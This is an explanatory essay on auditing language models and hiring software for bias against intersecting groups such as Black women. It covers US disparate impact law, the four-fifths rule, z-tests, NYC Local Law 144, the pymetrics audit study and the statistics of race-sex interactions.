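# Testing generative language models for intersectional bias

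## Bias audits, intersecting groups and generated text

A bias audit tests whether a decision process gives a good outcome, such as a job, promotion, loan or interview, to one group of people more often than to another. Auditors calculate the share of each group that received the outcome and compare the shares. The method developed in the United States alongside anti-discrimination law, and much of its vocabulary is legal. Researchers now also use it to test whether large language models, software that answers written requests with written text, favour some groups over others in their answers. The method does not transfer cleanly to these models, and it transfers worst for combined groups such as Black women.

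### Treatment and impact

American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. In disparate treatment, an employer deliberately treats someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. In disparate impact, a rule that is neutral on its face disadvantages one group, whatever the intent behind it. The doctrine of disparate impact goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971).

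Duke Power ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. The company kept Black workers in its Labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four operating departments. It ended that policy in 1965, the year the Civil Rights Act's ban on employment discrimination (Title VII) took effect, and instead required a high school diploma for a transfer out of Labor. New employees also had to pass two aptitude tests to work outside Labor, and existing employees without a diploma could later qualify for a transfer by passing two tests. The pass mark was near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

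None of these requirements mentioned race, and the court of appeals found that the company had not adopted them in order to discriminate. The Supreme Court did not overturn that finding but still ruled for the workers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer can defend such a practice by showing business necessity, meaning that the practice relates to job performance. Duke Power could not show this. White employees hired before the company required a diploma had continued to work satisfactorily and win promotions without one.

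A footnote reports that in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. It also cites a separate case in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. These pass rates are selection rates, meaning the share of each group that receives the favourable outcome. The Black selection rate was about a tenth of the white rate, a gap large enough to notice without a threshold. For smaller gaps, regulators settled on the four-fifths rule, a convention that treats a selection rate below 80% of the comparison group's as a sign of possible discrimination.

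Federal agencies have since turned against the disparate impact doctrine. An executive order in April 2025 told them to stop enforcing it, and the EEOC dropped its pending disparate impact cases a month later. In June 2026 the Justice Department published an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressed employers to discriminate by race. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the doctrine from its equal-credit rules, effective July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

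The statute has not changed. Another law firm, Epstein Becker Green, pointed out in *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026) that the Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC. Employees can still bring disparate impact claims in federal court, and state agencies can bring them under many state laws. One EEOC commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, objected to the retreat because employers increasingly use AI tools that may have their own biases. The method for comparing selection rates is the same regardless of who is required to use it.

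### Two designs for an audit

The older kind of audit uses an employer's or lender's records of past applicants. The records give each person's race and sex and show who got the job or the loan, and the auditor compares the groups' selection rates. The test results in the *Griggs* footnote are of this type. Records describe real people and real decisions, but the applicants differ in many ways at once. Black and white workers in North Carolina, for example, differed in schooling because the state had given Black children an inferior education in segregated schools. An auditor cannot tell from a gap in pass rates alone whether it reflects a response to race or to schooling. This matters less for a disparate impact claim, because the employer has to justify the schooling requirement either way.

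In the other design, the auditor makes up the applicants. The auditor writes fictitious applications with the same qualifications, puts a name common among white men on one copy and a name common among Black women on the other, and sends both to employers with real vacancies. In a hypothetical audit, 1,000 employers receive both copies, 100 call back the first applicant and 70 call back the second, so the selection rates are 10% and 7%. Only the name differed, so chance aside, the gap comes from the name or from whatever employers read into it. That is close to direct evidence of disparate treatment, which records seldom provide. However, because the applicants do not exist, the auditor can see who gets a call but not who would be hired or at what pay.

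Either way, the auditor must first decide which groups to compare. Auditors usually compare groups on one characteristic at a time, Black people with white people or women with men. Such a comparison can still hide a choice about a second characteristic. For example, the census figures in *Griggs* were offered as evidence about race but cover only men.

### Intersecting groups

Intersectionality is the idea that characteristics such as race and sex act together, so looking separately at how an employer treats Black people and how it treats women does not show how it treats Black women. The term comes from legal scholarship, and the standard example is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued the company over layoffs at its St. Louis plant.

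The Eighth Circuit's appeal decision, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), sets out the facts. General Motors kept women off most of the assembly line until May 1970. Some women made seats and upholstery in the cushion room, but none of them were Black. Before 1970 the plant employed only one Black woman, a janitor. The company then hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973, which brought the total to 155. In January 1974 a recession forced layoffs, and the union contract required the company to lay off the most recently hired workers first. The workforce fell by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378, and every Black woman except the janitor lost her job.

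A seniority rule of this sort is neutral on its face. It applied to workers hired after May 24, 1968, so white women who had started in the cushion room before that date were safe, as were Black men with the same seniority. Hardly any Black women could have had that seniority, because the company had not been hiring them.

The trial court ruled in 1976 that the plaintiffs could sue over "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". It then considered the sex and race claims separately. On sex, it noted that General Motors had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act and concluded that the seniority system did not perpetuate past sex discrimination, although those women were white. On race, it told the plaintiffs to join another suit pending against the company, though they objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. The judge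 also feared that allowing a combined category might multiply protected classes by the "mathematical principles of permutation and combination". This worry persuaded few later courts, but it is a fair statistical concern, since every added characteristic multiplies the number of groups that an auditor has to test. On appeal, the Eighth Circuit said that it did "not subscribe entirely" to the trial court's reasoning. It upheld part of the outcome on other grounds and sent part of the case back.

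Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, built a general argument from the case. If courts recognise sex discrimination only when it affects white women, and race discrimination only when it affects Black men, the law protects Black women only as far as their experience matches that of one of those groups. In Crenshaw's view, adding the two kinds of disadvantage together does not fix this, because the combined experience is more than their sum. White men who sue for "reverse discrimination" also bring a combined claim, since the employer need not have disfavoured white women or Black men, yet Crenshaw found no case in which a court had turned them away for combining race with sex. Like Black women, they are an intersectional subgroup, meaning people who share two or more characteristics, but courts were used to treating white men as the norm.

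A second case in the article bears more directly on measurement. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983) a Black woman alleged that her employer discriminated in promotions to supervisory and upper-level craft jobs. The courts would not let her represent all women, partly because she had complained of discrimination against her as a Black woman, so she could not use the company's overall figures on sex or race. She had to prove disparate impact from the figures for Black women alone. Black women held between 0% and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts in the years at issue. The appeals court observed that promoting two more would have brought them up to the expected number, and declined to find a disparity in that shortfall. Crenshaw notes in a footnote that a plaintiff in this position may not have enough Black women colleagues to make a statistically significant sample. An auditor who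 looks at Black women separately therefore also has to deal with small numbers.

In 1980 another federal appeals court held that Title VII protects Black women as a distinct group. The National Law Review (2024) reported that California was the first state to write protection for intersecting groups into its anti-discrimination statutes. The act took effect in January 2025 and covers "any combination" of protected characteristics.

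### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Developers set these probabilities by training the program on a very large body of writing. The user supplies a prompt, which is the request and any attached material. The program computes the probabilities for the first token of the answer, draws one token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a marker for the end.

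If a prompt asks for a job reference for a woman named Keisha, the model might follow "Keisha is a" with "dedicated" at a probability of 40%, "talented" at 25% and "reliable" at 15%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. One run may draw "dedicated" and the next "talented", and because each later sentence builds on that word, two letters from the same prompt can differ considerably. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most likely one, which removes most of the variation, though commercial services can still return slightly different answers to the same prompt. People mostly use these systems with some randomness.

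A single answer is weak evidence of bias because a model's answers can vary between runs. Suppose a model recommends an interview for a certain résumé in 70% of runs, whatever the name on it. An auditor who submits the résumé once under a white man's name and once under a Black woman's has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of seeing him recommended and her rejected, even though the name has no effect. An audit therefore needs to measure how often each kind of answer occurs over many runs.

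The matched-application design carries over fairly easily to generative language models. Auditors write counterfactual prompts that are identical except for the cue that signals a group, such as a name, a stated identity or a dialect. The legal categories fit less well. A gap between the model's responses to two such prompts looks like disparate treatment, since the same application fares differently under a different name, but it can arise without anyone intending it.

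### Two kinds of harm

Hiring and lending audits examine allocative harm, in which a group is denied a resource or an opportunity. A language model can contribute directly to this harm. For example, if a company uses a model to screen résumés and it recommends Black women for interviews less often than equally qualified white men, Black women lose interviews.

Models also produce a great deal of text that does not allocate jobs, loans or anything else. Such text can still cause representational harm, which means that it stereotypes, demeans or leaves out a group. For example, a model asked for short stories about office life might repeatedly make the Black woman the angry colleague. Employment law offers no ready-made measure of this harm, because there is no favourable outcome to count.

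### From a personnel file to a prompt

General Motors' records showed which of its workers were Black women, so the lawyers on both sides could argue about the layoffs without disputing who belonged in the count. A prompt usually has no real person behind it, so a test has to rely on a cue to indicate the group. The model may associate that cue with the wrong group, several groups, or none.

Moreover, each worker at the plant either kept a job in January 1974 or lost it, whereas reference letters have no such definite outcome. They vary in warmth and in the qualities they praise, such as intellect or punctuality, so somebody has to decide which letters count as favourable before anyone can compute a selection rate.

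The plant also had a fixed workforce of 8,561, including 155 Black women. An auditor of a language model can collect millions of answers, which partly solves the shortage of cases that defeated the plaintiff in *Moore*. But with enough runs, even a trivial difference between two prompts will become statistically significant, and a million answers about a single résumé with the name Keisha don't show how the model handles other names and other jobs.

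## The four-fifths rule in employment and lending

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted in 1978. The Guidelines set out when a test, interview or other hurdle deserves scrutiny. To get a group's impact ratio, the employer divides the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If 45% of women and 60% of men pass a test, the women's impact ratio is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Federal agencies generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for a substantially lower selection rate.

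A low ratio does not mean that the employer has broken the law, because the employer can still show that the selection procedure is related to the job. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can also count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. Auditors therefore usually report a significance test with the ratio.

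The rule was originally designed to measure marginal disparities, meaning gaps on one characteristic at a time, rather than gaps between intersecting groups. In questions and answers from 1979, the agencies told employers to compare races with each other and women with men, but said they did not have to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men. The agencies added only that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination.

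### The ratio and the z-test

The usual significance test is the pooled two-proportion z-test. It starts from the assumption that both groups have the same underlying chance of selection, so that any gap between their observed rates is luck. The best estimate of this common chance is the pooled rate p, the number of people selected from both groups together divided by the number who applied. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people with selection rates s₁ and s₂, the test statistic is

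z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

The denominator is the standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, which would happen by chance alone only 5% of the time. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) interpret the EEOC's standard as requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96.

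Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The pooled rate is 105/200, or 0.525. The standard error of the difference is √(0.525 × 0.475 × 0.02), about 0.071, so z is 0.15/0.071, or about 2.1. A smaller employer selects 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women. Its selection rates are the same, but the standard error rises to 0.158 and z drops to 0.95. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. A third employer, with 10,000 applicants of each sex, selects 50% of the men and 48% of the women. The standard error is about 0.007, and z is about 2.8.

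| Selected | Impact ratio | z | Below 0.8? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 and 45 of 100 | 0.75 | 2.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 of 20 and 9 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 | No | Yes |

The ratio does not account for the number of applicants. At the small employer, one more successful woman would have raised the women's rate to 50% and the ratio to 0.83, turning a fail into a pass. The same ratio can also describe very different gaps. Rates of 4% and 5% give 0.8, as do rates of 76% and 95%, but the difference is one applicant in a hundred in the first case and 19 in the second.

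The z-test has the opposite weakness, because z depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. With 20 people in each group, a gap would have to reach about 31 percentage points to be significant, so a z of 0.95 is poor evidence that the small employer treats women and men alike. With 10,000 in each group, 1.4 points is enough. An auditor who can generate 10,000 answers per group from a language model will often, like the third employer, find a gap that is almost certainly real but possibly too small to matter.

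### Which outcome is counted

The ratio changes if an auditor counts rejections instead of selections. The choice matters little when about half of the applicants succeed, but a great deal when one outcome is rare, as harmful text usually is. Suppose that 1% of the texts a model writes about one group are harmful, and 2% of its texts about another. The ratio of harm-free rates is 98/99, or about 0.99, which easily passes the four-fifths rule, even though the second group's rate of harmful text is twice the first group's.

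The harm-free ratio can fall below 0.8 only if more than 20% of the texts about the worse-treated group are harmful. Even if every text about the other group were harmless, a harm rate of 20% would give a ratio of exactly 0.8. A model would therefore pass if 15% of its answers about one group were insulting and none of its answers about another group were.

Unlike the ratio, the z-test gives the same result whichever outcome the auditor counts, because the gap between the two groups is one percentage point and p(1 − p) is the same in both cases. With 2,000 texts about each group, z is about 2.6 either way. But z does not measure the size of the harm, so an auditor still has to report the two rates, and should choose which outcome to count before seeing the results. Otherwise the auditor could pick whichever ratio, 0.99 or 2, supports the conclusion they want. The Guidelines do not settle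 the choice, since they set no threshold for a ratio of harms.

### Measures used in lending

Loan approvals show the same asymmetry. A lender that approves 95% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants has an approval ratio of 0.95, yet it turns down Black applicants twice as often. Fair-lending analysts generally use the approval ratio, which is calculated the same way as the impact ratio, but they usually fix the comparison group in advance, for example white applicants or men, instead of using the group with the highest approval rate. Lenders also often do not know their applicants' race. Mortgage lenders have to record it, but the equal-credit rules bar most other lenders from asking, so analysts infer it from surnames and addresses.

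Many lenders score applicants before approving or denying them. To compare two groups' scores, analysts use the standardised mean difference, which is one group's average score minus the comparison group's, divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If Black applicants average 680, white applicants average 710 and the standard deviation within each group is 60, the standardised difference is −30/60, or −0.5. The measure works on any scale and uses every score, including those far from the lender's cutoff.

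The standardised difference does not measure how many people lose a loan, because that depends on the cutoff. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a lender with a cutoff of 620 approves 93% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. With a cutoff of 740 and the same scores, it approves 31% and 16%, and the ratio falls to 0.51, although the standardised difference is unchanged.

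Neither measure accounts for differences in applicants' finances. To do that, analysts use regression, a statistical model that estimates how the outcome varies with group membership among applicants who are alike on other recorded variables, called controls, such as income, debt and credit history. Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants with low debts and 40% of those with high debts, whatever their race. If 70% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants have low debts, the overall approval rates are 75% and 55%, a ratio of 0.73. A regression that controls for debt would show no racial gap.

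That result is good evidence against disparate treatment, but it does not rule out disparate impact. The debt rule produces the gap, and the lender may then have to justify that rule. The choice of controls is contentious for this reason. Analysts who leave out a factor that lenders legitimately consider may wrongly attribute its effect to race, while controlling for a product of discrimination, such as a loan officer's subjective rating of the applicant, can hide real discrimination.

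Regressions on approvals often yield an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for an impact ratio. The odds of approval are the approval rate divided by the denial rate. At approval rates of 90% and 80%, the odds are 9 and 4, so the odds ratio is 0.44, while the impact ratio is 0.89. Applying the four-fifths threshold to an odds ratio would flag many gaps that the rule itself would not.

Counterfactual prompts remove much of the need for controls because the auditor gives every fictitious applicant the same income and debts. But they cannot show how a model's rules affect real applicants, whose incomes and debts differ by group. Even a model that ignored names could have a large disparate impact through the debt rule in the example.

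### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires impact ratios for some hiring software, including ratios for intersecting groups. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates and publish the impact ratios, but the law does not require the ratios to reach 0.8 or any other minimum.

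The city's rules require the auditor to calculate ratios for each sex, for each of seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for each of the 14 combinations of the two. The comparison group for the combinations is the one with the highest rate. With this many categories, one can easily have the highest rate by chance. If the tool selects 60% of every large category but happens to select 8 of the 10 people in a small one, the comparison rate becomes 80% and every large category gets a ratio of 0.75.

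The rules partly deal with this by letting the auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary explains the decision and still gives the category's numbers. But the precision of an estimate depends on the number of people in the category, not their share of the data. The auditor could leave out 19,000 people in a pool of a million applicants, which is enough for a very precise estimate, but would have to include a category of 10 people in a pool of 500. Splitting each racial group by sex makes a minority more likely to fall under 2%, so the exemption applies most often to the intersectional subgroups that the rules were supposed to bring in.

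Some tools give a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each category that scores above the median, the score that half of all applicants exceed. With this method, the auditor does not need to know how an employer uses the scores, but few employers interview half of their applicants. If the two groups in the lending example were the same size, the median would be 695 and the ratio there would be 0.67. An employer that interviewed only people scoring above 740 would have a ratio of 0.51, which the audit would not show.

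Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Because employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, a missing report does not prove a violation. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, which may mean that the tools are fair or that employers with worse results concluded that the law did not apply to them. The New York State Comptroller's office reported in December 2025 that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

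### Pooled results and single jobs

The city's rules also let a software vendor submit data from many employers for a single audit, and the official example appears to merge all of the data into one calculation. Bommasani and colleagues show how much merging can hide. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers, covering 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

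Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1. Applicants who score above 0.5 are recommended, and employers usually reject the rest without a human looking at them. The games include no questions about race, and the company tries to remove bias from each model before using it.

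When the researchers pooled all the applications, the company appeared to pass. Its models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled data.

The Guidelines assess discrimination job by job, so the researchers repeated the test for each position that had at least 30 applicants who reported their race. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false alarms across many tests, left 82 (10.6%). Those 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the rate of the most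 favoured group, 11,513 more of their applications would have succeeded. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, but the shortfall was larger, at 29,320 applications, because many more Asian people applied.

Pooling can hide disparities in two ways. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, as they would if a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Gaps in some jobs can also be diluted by many jobs without gaps. The pymetrics results look more like dilution, because only four positions were adverse to white applicants. Even grouping the positions by occupation brought nearly every ratio above 0.8. The exceptions were the ratios for Black and Asian applicants to architecture and engineering jobs, which were based on only 8 and 10 positions.

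The researchers also tested combinations of race and sex. The ratios below are averages over positions, so the figure for Black applicants is 0.84 here but 0.90 in the pooled data.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Average impact ratio | Adverse positions, after correction | Group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.84 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
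| White | 58.3% | 0.96 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 0.80 | 8.5% | 43.8% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 0.81 | 9.7% | 35.4% |
| White women | 58.2% | 0.91 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| White men | 58.3% | 0.92 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The ratio for Black women is 0.80, against 0.84 for Black applicants as a whole, but the ratios for white women and white men are also lower than the ratio for all white applicants. At least part of the drop comes from the benchmark, since the highest of eight rates tends to exceed the highest of four. In the pooled data, the models recommended Black women slightly more often than Black men. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the disparities follow race, regardless of gender. The last column is harder to dismiss, since almost 44% of Black women's applications went to positions that were adverse to Black women. The changed benchmark may also account for some of this, but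 the published figures do not show how much.

About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. The researchers had to leave out these applicants and the positions with too few reports, so they expect that they undercounted the harm. This is plausible for the number of people affected but less certain for the ratios, since people who report their race may differ from those who do not. The researchers also could not tell whether high scorers do the job better or whether a less discriminatory method would have served the employers equally well, and both questions matter in court. Finally, results for game-based tests may not hold for software that reads résumés.

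The same data suggest that some people may be rejected everywhere they apply, a harm that impact ratios cannot detect. Of the applicants who tried ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than if the decisions had been independent of one another. The researchers then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when the simulated applicants tried only positions connected to their actual choices through shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent some 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and the rejections looked independent. The difference suggests that reliance on a single vendor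 causes the repeated rejections, although the two sets of jobs and applicants also differed in other ways.

### The law in late 2026

In court, a selection-rate gap is only the first part of a disparate impact case. Under Title VII, a worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves this, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would work equally well with less disparate impact. Congress wrote this procedure into the statute in 1991.

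The current dispute is over whether the procedure pushes employers into another kind of discrimination. According to Executive Order 14281, issued against the doctrine in April 2025, it does, because an employer who fears a lawsuit over unequal results has a reason to balance its workforce by race. The Justice Department cited the order in December 2025 when it removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

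The department set out the full legal argument in June 2026, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better, and the Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every hiring practice disadvantages some group, so a rule against unequal results puts constant pressure on employers to take race into account. The government may not discriminate by race, and in the office's view it may not pressure private employers to do so either.

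The office reads Title VII's disparate impact provisions narrowly, as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination, rather than concluding that they must be struck down. It sets three conditions. An employer need only show that its practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The worker must prove that this specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused the gap. The worker must also identify an alternative that is equally effective, including in cost. The office objects in particular to the studies that employers use under the Guidelines to prove that a test predicts job performance. It counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study. Under the office's reading, statistics remain relevant as one piece of evidence about intent.

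This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion treats aptitude tests and high school diplomas as presumptively job-related, but the Supreme Court struck down those same requirements at Duke Power without finding any intent to discriminate. The Office responds that the case involved at least a serious risk of discriminatory intent, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect.

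The 1991 amendments are another difficulty for the office's position. Congress passed them largely to undo *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), in which the Supreme Court had made disparate impact cases harder to win. The act's stated purposes include codifying "business necessity" as the Court had used the term in *Griggs* and other cases before *Wards Cove*. If any rational business purpose is enough, the employer has little left to prove. Defenders of the doctrine can also cite *Ricci*, because it shows that Title VII already forbids an employer to throw out test results merely because of their racial pattern. The office replies that New Haven felt the pressure and gave in to it anyway. The Supreme Court left the constitutional question open in *Ricci* and has not decided it since.

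The EEOC is moving to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), it planned to issue a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360 reported that the rescission had reached the White House, but as of early December 2026 the commission does not appear to have published the final rule. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep hiring records by race, sex and ethnicity. This could matter more to auditors than the loss of the threshold, because without such records nobody can calculate a selection rate from real decisions.

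The rescission would not bind the other agencies that adopted the Guidelines, though some are moving the same way. OPM, the federal government's personnel office and successor to the Civil Service Commission, has removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31, 2026. The law firm NT Lakis, in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, expects limited practical consequences for private employers.

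Courts never had to follow the Guidelines. Under Title VII, the EEOC can make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, according to its regulatory plan (EEOC, 2026). Judges still relied on the Guidelines for decades, and according to the National Law Review, it is an open question whether they will continue to after the rescission. If they stop, employers too will lose an officially approved way to prove that a test is job-related.

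The change to the federal equal-credit rules took effect in July 2026, but lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of race or sex. Mortgages are a partial exception to the change because they also fall under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this act allows disparate impact claims, with safeguards against liability based on a statistical gap alone.

People can still bring private claims, and state laws still apply. Some states have strengthened theirs. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to bar employers from using artificial intelligence in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025 that cover both lending and employment. The National Law Review therefore advises employers to keep collecting and analysing their hiring data, and notes that the strictest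 jurisdiction increasingly sets the standard for companies operating in several states.

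## When a disparity is intersectional

New York's rules require impact ratios for combinations of race and sex. A low ratio for Black women may mean only that they do worse than the best-treated group. They may also do worse than both women in general and Black people in general. The strongest claim is that they do worse than the combined separate effects of race and sex would predict, a pattern statisticians call an interaction.

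The table gives interview rates at three hypothetical employers, each with equal numbers of applicants from the four groups.

| Employer | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Bank | 60% | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| Hospital | 60% | 50% | 45% | 20% |

The retailer interviews Black women less often than white men, but no less often than white women. This is a sex gap, and race plays no part in it. At the bank, the 35% for Black women is below both the rate for all women (42.5%) and the rate for all Black applicants (40%). Even so, the two disadvantages simply add up. Among men, being Black lowers the rate by 15 points, and among white applicants, being a woman lowers it by 10. Subtracting both from 60% gives 35%. The same subtraction predicts 35% at the hospital, but the hospital interviews only 20% of Black women, so the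 interaction is −15 points. As a formula:

interaction = (Black women − Black men) − (white women − white men)

Black women's impact ratios are 0.67, 0.58 and 0.33, so all three employers fail the four-fifths rule, but they need different remedies. The retailer has to change how it treats women. If the hospital closed only its general race and sex gaps, Black women would still be 15 points behind everyone else.

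Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found a clear interaction when they tested commercial face recognition systems. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, cites their error rates, which ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for Black women. Rates were at most 7.1% for white women and 12.0% for Black men. If the effects of race and gender simply added together, even a system with both of those maximum rates and no errors on white men would have an error rate of only 19.1% for Black women, below the lowest rate observed.

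The pooled pymetrics data show no such pattern. Adding the separate race and gender differences predicts a recommendation rate of 51.9% for Black women, about 1 percentage point below their actual rate of 53.0%.

A group can have a negative interaction without being at a disadvantage. Suppose an employer interviews 40% of white men, 60% of white women, 60% of Black men and 70% of Black women. The rate for Black women is ten percentage points below the 80% predicted by adding the two 20-point differences to the rate for white men, but it is still the highest of the four. An auditor who reports only the interaction would leave this out.

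### Adding or multiplying

These calculations add and subtract percentage points. Multiplying ratios instead can give a different answer about whether an interaction exists. For example, a law firm might interview 80% of white men, 60% of white women, 40% of Black men and 30% of Black women. White women's rate is 20 points below white men's and Black men's is 40 points below, so adding the two gaps predicts a rate of 20% for Black women. Their actual rate is ten points higher, which is an interaction in their favour. As ratios, white women's rate is 0.75 times white men's and Black men's is 0.5 times white men's. Multiplying these predicts a rate of 0.75 × 0.5 × 80% = 30% for Black women, which matches their actual rate, so there is no interaction on this measure.

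The multiplicative answer also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The law firm rejects 20% of white men, 40% of white women, 60% of Black men and 70% of Black women. White women's rejection rate is twice that of white men, and Black men's is three times as high. Multiplying these ratios gives a predicted rate for Black women six times that of white men, or 120%, which is impossible. On the additive scale, switching from interviews to rejections changes only the sign of the ten-point gap between the predicted and actual rates.

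When both characteristics lower the selection rate, the multiplicative prediction for the subgroup is always higher than the additive one. At the hospital, the rate for Black women is below both the additive prediction (35%) and the multiplicative one (37.5%), so the choice of scale does not matter there. At the bank, their 35% rate matches the additive prediction but is slightly below the multiplicative one.

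The four-fifths rule divides one rate by another, so it measures disparity on a multiplicative scale. On that scale, two acceptable ratios can combine into an unacceptable one. Suppose an employer interviews 60% of white men, 51% of white women, 51% of Black men and 43% of Black women. The ratio is 0.85 for women against men and 0.85 for Black applicants against white applicants, and both pass the 0.8 threshold. The ratio for Black women against white men is 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72, which fails. There is no interaction on this scale, so an auditor who tested the two characteristics separately and then looked for an interaction would find nothing wrong.

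Neither scale is always correct. Differences in percentage points translate directly into the number of people who lose an interview, while ratios are closer to the legal convention. An auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results and publish all four rates, so that readers can calculate the disparity on the other scale. Detecting an interaction also takes much more data than detecting a simple gap of the same size.

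### Fairness gerrymandering

Separate tests of race and sex can also miss the largest possible disparity. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after drawing electoral districts to favour one party. They imagine a classifier (a program that sorts people into yes and no) that accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everybody else. The four groups are equal in size.

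| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier accepts all Black men and white women and rejects all Black women and white men. Men and women therefore have the same acceptance rate, as do Black and white people. Both impact ratios are 1 and both z statistics are 0, and more data would not change that. The disparity is entirely an interaction between race and gender, because being a woman raises a white person's chance of acceptance from 0% to 100% and lowers a Black person's from 100% to 0%.

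Real systems are unlikely to be this extreme, but Kearns and colleagues found similar, weaker violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. These violations can arise without anyone intending them, because training a program to equalise rates by race and by sex does not require it to equalise them between the sexes within each race.

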